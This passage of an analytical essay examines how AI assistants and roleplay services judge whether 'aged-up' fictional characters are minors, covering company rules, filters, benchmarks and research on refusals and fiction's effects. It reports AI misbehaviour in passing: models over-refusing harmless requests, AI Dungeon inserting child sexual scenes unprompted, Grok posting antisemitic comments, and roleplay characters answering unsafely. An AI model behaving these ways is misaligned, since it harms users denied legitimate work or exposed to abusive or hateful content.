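An instruction can also change after it is published. In July 2025 an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt led it to post antisemitic comments. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, that the risk framework xAI issued the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. xAI may well have rewritten its instruction on age since January.

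Google is harder to compare, because by Chan's count only OpenAI and Anthropic had published behaviour specifications. Google DeepMind once wrote rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan finds it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. Google can still forbid material in its terms for users, but outsiders lack a detailed account of how its assistant, Gemini, should treat a borderline case.

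### Bans, warnings and reports

OpenAI also bans people who try to get its models to write stories that put minors in sexual situations, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Software looks for these attempts, and trained staff read a conversation only if the software flags it. On AO3, a case begins with a reader's complaint instead. In both places, a person may end up judging the character's age with more time than the model had.

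When apparent child sexual abuse material is involved, OpenAI reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. The company doesn't say when a text-only story would qualify. It also holds developers responsible for what happens in apps they build on its models. If a developer's user tries to generate abuse material, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who let a persistent pattern continue.

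In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced new, milder interventions meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), a user who tries to generate abuse material or related content now sees a warning with a link to specialist support and loses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations still lead to a permanent ban. In 2025 OpenAI had said it banned accounts immediately, and the newspaper's account doesn't make clear which violations still lead to an immediate ban.

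For a fan whose characters really are adults, a suspension would be worse than an over-refusal because it blocks all use of the account for a day. A warning that assumes a sexual interest in children would also be distressing to receive by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems "aren't foolproof", though it was referring to abuse they fail to catch.

Anthropic also monitors use. It keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to check for safety problems, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

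### How well the models follow the rules

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. Researchers wrote the conversations with help from AI models and reviewed each one by hand. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times from 1 to 7 against the Spec and a short marking guide. A response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

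GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, complied 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking did best, at 89%, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87%. These figures average over everything in the Spec, including tone and the quality of the work, and give no extra weight to serious failures, so they don't show that the models broke the rule on minors in more than a tenth of cases. Guo and Wolfe also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

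Guo and Wolfe's report gives no separate score for sexual content involving minors, let alone for aged-up characters. The set averages fewer than three conversations per point, so a separate score might reveal a model that ignored the rule completely, but it couldn't show how a model handles a character who is twelve in canon and thirty in the request, but whose age in the story falls somewhere in between. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and they plan to add longer and harder cases.

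Chan argues that public evidence of this kind is patchy across the industry and that companies should report results for each behaviour they promise. He uses the ban on sexual content involving minors as an example of a rule whose violation might deserve faster investigation than most. He also thinks that never producing a certain kind of content is easier to assess than balancing two principles. That is true when everybody can recognize the content, but with an aged-up character, the human or model grader must first decide whether the story portrays a child, which is the judgement the test is supposed to measure.

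A single compliance rate could also mislead by hiding needless refusals. An assistant that refused every love story about anyone who had ever been a child in canon would never break the minors rule, but it would wrongly refuse every convincing story about two pensioners who once shared a classroom. OpenAI counts needless refusals as violations in many of the Spec's examples. A useful test would report them separately from breaches of the minors rule.

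OpenAI says American law forbids safety testers to use child sexual abuse material, even if simulated, to probe a model for weaknesses, and it has supported a New York bill that would protect some of this work. But testing whether a model can judge a character's age doesn't require sexual content. Researchers could give it the trophy story, the scene on the train and a chapter about the bakery's tax bill, and ask how old the woman or girl in each seems. They could then compare its answers with those of human readers, who would judge the characters much as Haverals and Joosen's annotators sorted those in Kuijer's books.

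## How AI story and roleplay services treat aged-up characters

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had to start policing characters' ages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched the game in December 2019 and moved it to OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3 model in July 2020.

### The AI Dungeon filter of 2021

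By early 2021 some players were using AI Dungeon to produce sexual stories about children. Latitude and OpenAI give different accounts of how this came to light. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI said it found the stories in April with a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude recalls that it learned players were publishing such stories and told OpenAI. Wired also reports that players had complained since the game's first months that it sometimes introduced such scenes on its own.

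OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit this content. Latitude agreed with the ban, but says it had to choose between building its own filter in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. It thought OpenAI might shut the game down. According to Utah Business, Latitude switched on its own filter in late April without warning players and explained it in a blog post on 27 April.

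The filter made strange mistakes. Players complained that it flagged an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word. When the same player played a mother, the game would not mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but missed.

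Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. Such software can detect a number or a word for children, but it can't distinguish a person's age from a computer's or identify which person in a scene is the child. It also can't check a character's stated age against the rest of the story.

Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might then read the player's other stories. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that this happened in very few cases. But players had thought of their adventures as private, and some had used them almost as a diary. One was writing about their own experience of sexual abuse in childhood. The LiveJournal suspensions had also affected survivors of abuse.

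The timing made things worse because a security researcher had just revealed a flaw that exposed every story in the game, and had analysed a sample of 188,000 adventures. About 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. That figure covers sexual stories of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many involved children, but it suggests how much intimate writing the staff might have read.

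Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake, and others lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written. Community members found unsafe text in the stories Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed the text and trained a new version, then discovered that OpenAI had trained the underlying model on unsafe text too.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Techdirt notes that these models were slower. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier. It says players now rarely have trouble with the filters, but it has not published an error rate.

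### How the services judge age now

The services' current rules depend much more on how a story portrays its characters. JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content*, revised in June 2026, deals with aging up most directly. JanitorAI is a roleplay site for adults, where users create characters for others to talk to. The site doesn't allow canonical minors at their original age, but allows them as adults if the whole portrayal is clear, consistent and credible. Stating an adult age isn't enough, because the character's life, history and relationships must all fit an adult.

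If the portrayal isn't credible, JanitorAI treats the character as the minor from canon, so the girl in the trophy story would count as twelve. AO3 and JanitorAI would probably agree about her and about the bakery owner with the late taxes, but disagree about the girl arguing over chess on the train. AO3 presumes that she is an adult because nothing in the scene indicates otherwise. JanitorAI requires the creator to show that she is an adult, so a portrayal that leaves her age unclear fails.

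JanitorAI's rules for canon characters were already similar in October 2025. Its *Content Guidelines* asked for a character who was adult in mind and body, and ruled out an "older version of their minor self" whose development hadn't changed. The current rules also limit aging up to fictional characters, so JanitorAI doesn't accept a real child as an adult, whatever age the creator gives.

The *Content Creation Policy* (2026) of ISEKAI ZERO, a service for interactive stories, counts a character as underage if the character is under 18, looks like a child or has the mind of a child. A three-hundred-year-old spirit who looks like a child is therefore underage, and so is a character with an adult body and a child's mind.

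Rules about mentality can cover more characters than the companies probably intended. In a passage about characters who mentally revert to childhood, JanitorAI treats a character who loses full adult cognition and independence as a minor. Read literally, that would include an 80-year-old woman with dementia. ISEKAI ZERO's rule could likewise classify a 40-year-old man with an intellectual disability as a child. Moderators may well not apply the rules this way, but neither company explains how to tell these adults from the characters it is concerned about.

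ISEKAI ZERO bans all sexual content about characters from copyrighted works, so most fan fiction on the service can't be sexual, whether its characters were always adults or have been aged up. Non-sexual fan fiction is welcome, according to ISEKAI ZERO's *Content Creator Guide*, but creators can't earn money from it.

ISEKAI ZERO also bans stories in which a guardian, teacher or mentor later pursues a romance with someone they looked after as a child, however old that person is now. This addresses part of the critics' objection to aging up, their unease about the man who courts a woman he used to babysit. The ban is based on the characters' earlier relationship, which making the younger one an adult doesn't change.

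Storychat's rules are harder to interpret. One set of guidelines (Storychat, 2026) bans sexual content about "aged-up" characters "who are depicted, described, or coded as minors". That wording could allow a former pupil whom the story convincingly portrays as forty. A shorter set of Storychat guidelines with the same date bans sexual content about minors "including fictional, AI-generated, or 'aged-up' characters", with no exceptions. The most natural reading of this version excludes her because of her canonical age. The company may have meant the shorter version as a summary of the first, but it sets a different standard.

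AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* are ambiguous in a similar way. They prohibit sexual content about "established underage characters from media", but don't specify whether this covers a character who is a child in the original work and an adult in the user's story. They also reject any disclaimer about characters' ages that the context contradicts. This second rule depends on how the story portrays the character, while the first could depend on the character's age in canon.

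Character.AI, one of the largest services for talking to invented characters, bans all pornographic content and child exploitation. The clauses quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, contain no test for a character's age. Character.AI's best-known age rule, which Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025, applies to users and bans those under 18 from chatting with its characters.

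### Who checks, and what they check

These services' written rules differ in how much of a user's activity they cover. In the table below, a persona is the character a user plays in a conversation.

| Service | What the written rules cover | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Published stories, images, comments and user profiles | Rating software and moderators |
| Character.AI | Content and conduct on the service | Software, human reviewers and filters on the model |
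| ISEKAI ZERO | What creators write, but not the AI's replies | Scanning software, then human moderators |
| JanitorAI | Characters, personas, comments and public chats, among other things | Moderators |
| Storychat | Characters, stories and what users try to generate | Software, users' reports and human moderators |

AI Dungeon's rules for published work don't apply to private stories, which are the default. Instead, an automatic limit on the model is meant to prevent private stories from including content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the system writes several possible replies to each message so that it can deliver another if one fails the check. When the model reaches the limit, no human reviews the story and the player faces no penalty. Latitude's choice is understandable after 2021, since players can't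 lose their accounts over something the model wrote. But the company doesn't explain how the private filter decides that a character is a child, so its published rules may not be a good guide to what players encounter.

Authorized Storychat staff may read private chats for reasons such as safety or a legal request, and the company logs each time they do. JanitorAI's rules on personas prohibit playing an underage character as well as creating one.

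Creators don't always learn why a character was removed. JanitorAI warns in its *Content Guidelines Glossary* that it won't explain decisions in detail, and that it may remove a character under the heading "Minor Content" because the description of their age was vague or contradictory. The heading therefore doesn't show that a moderator concluded the character was a child. A creator whose forty-year-old character was removed through a misreading would have little information about what went wrong. ISEKAI ZERO gives reasons and hears most appeals, but not appeals against bans for sexualizing underage characters, where a wrong judgement about age would harm the creator most.

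### From the profile to the conversation

On a roleplay service, a creator typically writes a character's profile, and other users then hold their own conversations with the character. A moderator can review the profile before anyone uses it but can review a conversation only after it has begun.

The profile influences those conversations but doesn't control them. Each time the user sends a message, the service gives the model a block of text that usually includes the profile and the latest part of the chat, and the model writes a plausible continuation. At the start, the profile is most of that text. After two hundred messages, it may be a small part, and the recent messages have more influence on what the model writes next.

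The model may also have lost some of the profile, as ChatGPT can lose the early chapters of a long story. JanitorAI tells creators that its system doesn't reliably retain everything they write about a character, and the lost text may be what established that the character is an adult.

A familiar character's name can lead a model to draw on canon even when her profile makes her an adult. The model has probably seen far more text about the heroine of a popular children's series at twelve than about one fan's version of her at thirty-five. Suppose her profile says she is a baker. When a user asks on the first evening what she did that morning, the model writes that she opened the shop. A month later, after a long conversation about other things, it might write that she went to a maths lesson at school, even though the user hasn't asked for a child and the profile that the moderators approved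 hasn't changed.

Users also move stories through time for ordinary reasons. Someone might ask the baker to remember her first day at school, and the story might stay there for several pages. She is a child in those pages, even if her profile says she is an adult, and an adult again when the scene returns to the shop. The service has to change its judgement of her age twice within one conversation.

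There is little direct evidence about how often characters drift in this way. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026), the largest test of these services, covered 16 of them, including Character.AI and JanitorAI. The researchers put 5,000 difficult questions to 100 popular characters on each service, then to 100 others, and used another model to judge the answers. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the general models used as a baseline.

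Those figures cover 16 kinds of risk, including fraud and privacy, so they don't specifically measure mistakes about age. Wei and colleagues also point out that an unsafe answer isn't always a fault in fiction, since a story needs villains. They started a new chat for every question, so they couldn't observe how characters behave in long conversations, which they suggest testing next. Their finding that safety varied considerably between characters on the same service is more useful here, because it suggests that checking the underlying model once doesn't show how each character will behave.

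ISEKAI ZERO tries to make the conversation follow the character's profile. When a story includes an underage character, its creator or a moderator has to turn on a setting that blocks sexual content, whatever the players type. The setting doesn't depend on the model following the profile, but someone must have recognized the character as a child at the start. The company's policy doesn't describe any way for the setting to respond if an adult character becomes a child during play. ISEKAI ZERO doesn't hold creators responsible for unexpected replies, which seems fair, but it means users can't count on a careful profile to prevent them.

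Services can check the model's replies instead. AI Dungeon does this in private play and also sends the model's output to an outside company, Hive, which scores it against the level of mature content the player has chosen. Storychat monitors conversations for prohibited patterns but concedes that it can't guarantee such content will never appear.

A check on a single reply covers what the model has just written but may miss who the characters are, which is the opposite of the weakness in a profile check. Two people quarrelling over a broken window could be children or adults, and the passage that establishes their age may be fifty messages back. Software that processed the whole story could be more accurate without involving a human reader, but a player who thought it had misclassified a character would have to let someone read the story to prove it.

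## Whether an AI tool should be stricter than an archive

AI companies forbid some of the stories that AO3 keeps. People who favour stricter rules for AI argue that the tool writes the story, whereas an archive only hosts it, and that the tool can't determine why somebody wants the story. They add that it can produce stories in private and without limit, and that wrongly agreeing to a request is far worse than wrongly refusing one.

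### Writing a story and hosting one

AO3, like a library, can host stories that its volunteers find repellent without writing them, but an AI company's model writes the text itself. A chatbot's refusal also takes less away than an archive's deletion, because the user can still write the story alone and post it on AO3. That option is less useful to a fan who can't easily write without help, for instance because of a disability.

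One user objects to this way of thinking in *Censorship makes writing an adult novel with ChatGPT impossible*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The user argues that a paid creative tool shouldn't be an "ideological gatekeeper", that a private exchange with an AI isn't publication, and that the tool should honour any lawful request for private use. The point about publication has some force, because AO3's warnings protect readers who might come across a story by accident, and a private chat has no such readers. But a private chat also has nobody to report a mistake, and the tool still writes the text.

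Not knowing the user's purpose is a weaker reason for an AI tool to be stricter than it first appears, because AO3 doesn't know its authors' motives either. Fans have argued over whether a story reveals its author's motives without settling the question. The AI companies' bans also apply whatever the user's purpose is.

A user's purpose affects how far to trust a stated age. Some users try hard to obtain sexual material about minors, and OpenAI reports that some open new accounts after a ban. If a tool accepted any stated adult age, these users would have a reason to give one. An AO3 author gains much less by misstating a character's age, because the story stays up either way. A stated adult age is therefore weaker evidence in a request to an AI tool than in a story on an archive, even if most people making such requests are honest.

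Scale adds to the worry. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) stresses that users of AI image tools can tailor what they produce and make as much as they like, unsupervised. The paper is about images and video, but a chatbot can also tailor a story and continue it for as long as the user replies. An AO3 volunteer who misjudges a character's age gets one story wrong, while a model with a bad rule may repeat the error in thousands of conversations. This is more a reason to get the rule right than to make it strict, since a needlessly strict rule repeats its errors just as often.

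### The cost of each mistake

The claim that a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no can be made exact. Let *p* be the chance that the character, as portrayed, is a minor. Let *M* be the cost of a wrong yes, meaning sexual content about a minor, and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing a story about an adult. Writing the story then has an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to:

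*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

If a wrong yes and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the tool should refuse once the character is more likely than not to be a minor. If a wrong yes is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests that each have a 1% chance of portraying a minor. Writing them all would produce about 100 wrong yeses, which together are as bad as 9,900 wrong refusals. Refusing them all would produce about 9,900 wrong refusals, so the two policies are equally bad at this threshold.

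AO3 and an AI company can therefore treat the same character differently without disagreeing about her. If AO3 wrongly accepts that a character is an adult, the only result is a missing label, so *M* isn't much larger than *R* and it makes sense to presume adulthood. An AI tool that makes the same mistake has written the story, so *M* is much larger.

How bad each kind of mistake is matters most when a character's age is unclear. The retired ferry captain is clearly an adult and the girl in the trophy story is clearly a child, so almost any weighting of the two mistakes gives the same answers for them. For the scene on the train, the weighting can change the answer. If a careful reader put the chance that it portrays a minor at 20%, a tool should refuse sexual content about its characters whenever wrongly agreeing is more than four times as bad as wrongly refusing.

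Nobody has measured *M* or *R*, and the figure of 99 is only an illustration. The chance *p* is no easier to estimate. With a 1% threshold, a model would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, which human readers probably couldn't do reliably either. The formula is better for showing whether a consideration favors more or less strictness than for setting an exact threshold.

The harm done by a wrong refusal depends partly on how the company refuses. An assistant that offers a non-sexual version of the scene does the writer little harm. If it also suspends the account and warns the writer about child abuse, a mistake does far more. If that makes a wrong refusal five times as harmful while *M* stays the same, the threshold rises from 1% to almost 5%. A company could therefore reasonably decline a scene on evidence that wouldn't justify a suspension.

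### Why many people won't weigh the ban

Many people think this arithmetic misdescribes the problem. Weighing a sexual story about a child against a novelist's inconvenience implies that enough inconvenience could justify the story. They regard the ban as absolute, like the rule that doctors must not sleep with their patients, whatever the benefits. Anthropic tells Claude "never" to create such content and lists no benefit to the user that could justify an exception. OpenAI likewise makes its ban a root-level rule.

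There is also a practical argument for this. If a model would break the rule for a good enough reason, users would supply reasons, and a model that talks to millions of people would eventually accept a bad one. Under a rule without exceptions, literary merit, payment and proof that the user is an adult are all irrelevant once the character is a child.

An absolute ban is different from an infinite *M*. If *M* were infinite, the threshold in the formula would fall to zero, and the tool would have to refuse every love story in which there was any chance that a character was under 18, which hardly anyone wants. Defenders of an absolute ban can avoid this by separating the rule from the question of whether a case falls under it. A judge who believes murder is never excusable still has to decide whether the defendant did it, and how sure to be before convicting.

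Most of the difficulty with aged-up characters is in judging whether a character is really an adult. Someone has to decide how much doubt about a character's age is too much, and it's hard to see how to do that without comparing the harm of allowing a story about a child with the harm of refusing one about an adult. The absolutist can accept that comparison and still hold that no story, however good, excuses a known violation.

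### When the tool refuses stories about adults

Critics of strict tools reply that companies carefully count the requests they wrongly allow but hardly count the ones they wrongly refuse. Refusing a scene about two married pensioners does no visible damage, so a company can easily set *R* too low. Penn Engineering reported on an audit in which automated moderation stopped ChatGPT from producing material that had already been on television. The audit is several years old and wasn't about characters' ages, but it shows a tool applying a stricter standard to fiction than broadcasters did.

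Frequent refusals also don't guarantee safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, and measured both how often each one refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. These are four of their results on a set of borderline prompts:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
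|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models that refuse too much react to surface signs of risk instead of working out what the user wants. In one of their examples, a model refused a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

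The study compares different models, some of which are better than others at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so it doesn't show that a company can reduce one model's over-refusal without making it answer more harmful requests. If a model judges ages poorly, reducing one kind of mistake will increase the other until its judgement improves. The models in the study are also small or old by current standards, and none of the four sets of prompts tested whether models could tell if a fictional character was a minor. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed well about over-refusal but much less about what counted as unsafe.

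Critics also expect mistaken refusals to affect some kinds of stories more than others. AO3 worries that readers report same-sex romances too readily, and automated moderation seems to have a related problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gays". The services tended to flag harmless text containing such words and to miss hatred of LGBT people that avoided them.

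Other evidence is more anecdotal. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imagined system for removing sexual images from social media. They argued that such systems associate queerness with sexual deviancy and so remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people regardless of context. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes an artist who asked an image generator for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times and was blocked five times. There was no matching set of requests for straight couples, so we can't tell how much of that was bias. In 2023 the journalist Robertson reported in *ChatGPT doesn’t want to write your Stucky fanfic* that ChatGPT sometimes refused to pair two adult male superheroes.

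None of this shows that AI tools are more likely to mistake aged-up characters for children when the couple is gay, but researchers could test it cheaply. *Safe but scripted* tested four models on ten romance prompts, each written in three versions, for two men, two women, and a man and a woman, and compared the 120 resulting texts for bias and stereotypes. Researchers could use the same design with couples who were once pupils in a children's series, and count refusals. If the ages and circumstances matched but the answers differed, the tool would be responding to something other than age. That would be a reason to fix how the tool applies the ban, but it wouldn't be a reason to drop the ban.

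### Whether fictional material affects what people do

A more radical reply is that fiction harms no one, so wrongly allowing a story does little harm even when the character is a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace a careful version to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who suggested in 2018 that sexual material might not be inherently harmful if no real child was involved, and that it might prevent abuse by giving some people another outlet.

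Ó Ciardha and colleagues answer by listing seven kinds of harm from AI-generated abuse images. Some hardly apply to prose about invented characters, because investigators won't mistake a story for a photograph of a child who needs rescuing, and the story doesn't use a real child's face. Two could apply to text. One is normalization, in which people come to see abuse as less serious. The other is a gateway effect, in which people who might have held back start with material that seems safe and then go further. The researchers concede that there is little direct evidence that beliefs minimizing harm lead to offending. They also leave open whether some carefully controlled synthetic material could help a few people avoid offending, but say that anyone who calls AI-generated abuse material harmless needs extraordinary evidence.

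There is little research on written fiction. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, reviewed work on fictional material of all kinds, including stories and fan fiction, and found very little data. According to the review, such material might raise risk by strengthening a person's sexual interest in children and encouraging the belief that acting on it is acceptable, or lower risk by relieving the interest without involving a child. It was not known which effect is more common, or in whom.

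Two of those researchers, Lievesley and Harper, have since surveyed two groups of people attracted to children, one of 265 and one of 733, in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (2026). In the larger group, people who used fictional material about children reported more willingness to offend, but the link disappeared when the analysis took other factors into account. Willingness was higher among people with more permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children, and lower among those who were more sexually satisfied.

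This is some evidence against a simple gateway effect, but the design can't rule one out. Lievesley and Harper measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. And if fictional material makes people's attitudes more permissive, adjusting for attitudes will hide part of its effect.

The conference poster *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of about 3,000 members of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. Of the 1,196 who viewed only fictional material, 6 (0.5%) reported sexual contact with a child, compared with 141 (7.8%) of the 1,807 who also viewed material showing real children.

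That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that fictional material kept anyone from offending. People who avoid images of real abuse may already be more cautious or more concerned about children. Most of the sample used both kinds, so fiction evidently hadn't replaced the real material for them. Even in the fictional-only group, about 42% rated their inclination to watch pornography showing a real child above the lowest score. The survey also questioned people only once, so some of that group may have moved on to real material later.

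The evidence that people escalate mostly concerns images of real abuse. For *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people who were searching for such images on the dark web. After viewing them, 42% had sought contact with children online, and 58% feared that viewing might lead them to a sexual act with a child or adult. The respondents volunteered, and the survey doesn't establish that viewing the images caused them to seek contact.

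Official records give a different impression. *Pathways to onset of contact child sexual abuse*, a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology by Wolbers, Wrightson-Hester and colleagues (2026), covers 23 studies of how adults came to abuse children in person. One followed 255 people caught with abuse material over 20 years, and only 10 (4%) had a later recorded contact offence. Records miss abuse that nobody reports, so the true number may be higher. In another study, 37 of 57 offenders in treatment recalled sexual fantasies about children before their first offence. Most of the 23 studies had no comparison group. This matters because more than half of Lievesley and Harper's respondents, who weren't in prison, had such fantasies daily or almost daily, so a history of them doesn't by itself predict who will offend.

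This research shows neither that written fiction leads people to abuse children nor that it is safe. It also concerns material about children, and a story that convincingly portrays two former classmates at fifty isn't that kind of material. The studies can therefore help us judge how bad it would be for a tool to allow a story it should have refused, but not whether the characters in a story are adults. People who think the ban is absolute don't need the studies, because they object to the material regardless of its effects.

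Child-protection bodies would rather act before the evidence is complete. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds and helps remove abuse images online. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its announcement *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The same announcement cites a poll in which 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The poll result shows broad support for safeguards, but not for any particular way of judging a character's age.

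Text is outside the charity's main remit, but its annual report on AI, IWF (2026), says chatbots carry serious risks even when they produce no images. They could give offenders practical information, it warns, or let them simulate sexual conversations with children. The charity fears this normalizes abuse and gives people a way to act on sexual thoughts about children. The report also says AI-generated abuse imagery may increase the risk of contact offending, but it cites Ó Ciardha and colleagues on escalation, so the two reports aren't independent evidence.

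The IWF's concern about simulated conversation applies more directly to roleplay services than to general assistants that draft a chapter. In a roleplay the user takes part in the conversation, so if the service starts writing the character as a child again, the user is talking with a child character rather than reading about one. Roleplay services therefore have a reason to be at least as careful as general assistants, even though some market themselves as more permissive.

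### How much of the line to publish

However strict a company is, it also has to decide how precisely to tell users what it prohibits. The argument for detail is that a fan who could lose an account over a story should be able to find out the rule beforehand. Participants in *Queering the Audits* complained that vague policies leave creators unable to understand or contest a removal. Researchers quoted by UChicago CS also want more transparent content rules for generative AI, which they think would help users satisfy their curiosity with less harm. On AO3, a reader who reports a permitted story normally gets an email explaining why the site allows that type of content.

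The argument against giving detail is that it also helps people who want to disguise a child as an adult, which is why Claude doesn't explain how it recognized a problem. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to educational material about grooming, where Claude describes general patterns but doesn't compile annotated lists of what abusers say. Such a list would be of little extra help to a parent and could give an abuser a script. Openness is less risky for AO3, because someone who learns its rules perfectly can only change a label.

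Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the kind of test. AI Dungeon's 2021 filter looked for particular words, which are only rough signs of a character's age. Publishing a list like that would make it useless, because people could avoid the words without changing the character. Publication weakens a standard based on the whole portrayal much less, because a writer who studies it and then produces a character who is an adult in every respect has followed the rule.

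So a company could publish its full standard without disclosing the signals its software uses to apply it. JanitorAI already does roughly this, since it publishes its test for an adult portrayal but not its detailed reasons for each removal. Publishing the standard gives writers fair notice of the rule, but it doesn't help a writer whose forty-year-old character the software has misclassified. A human reviewer could correct that mistake without revealing what triggered it.
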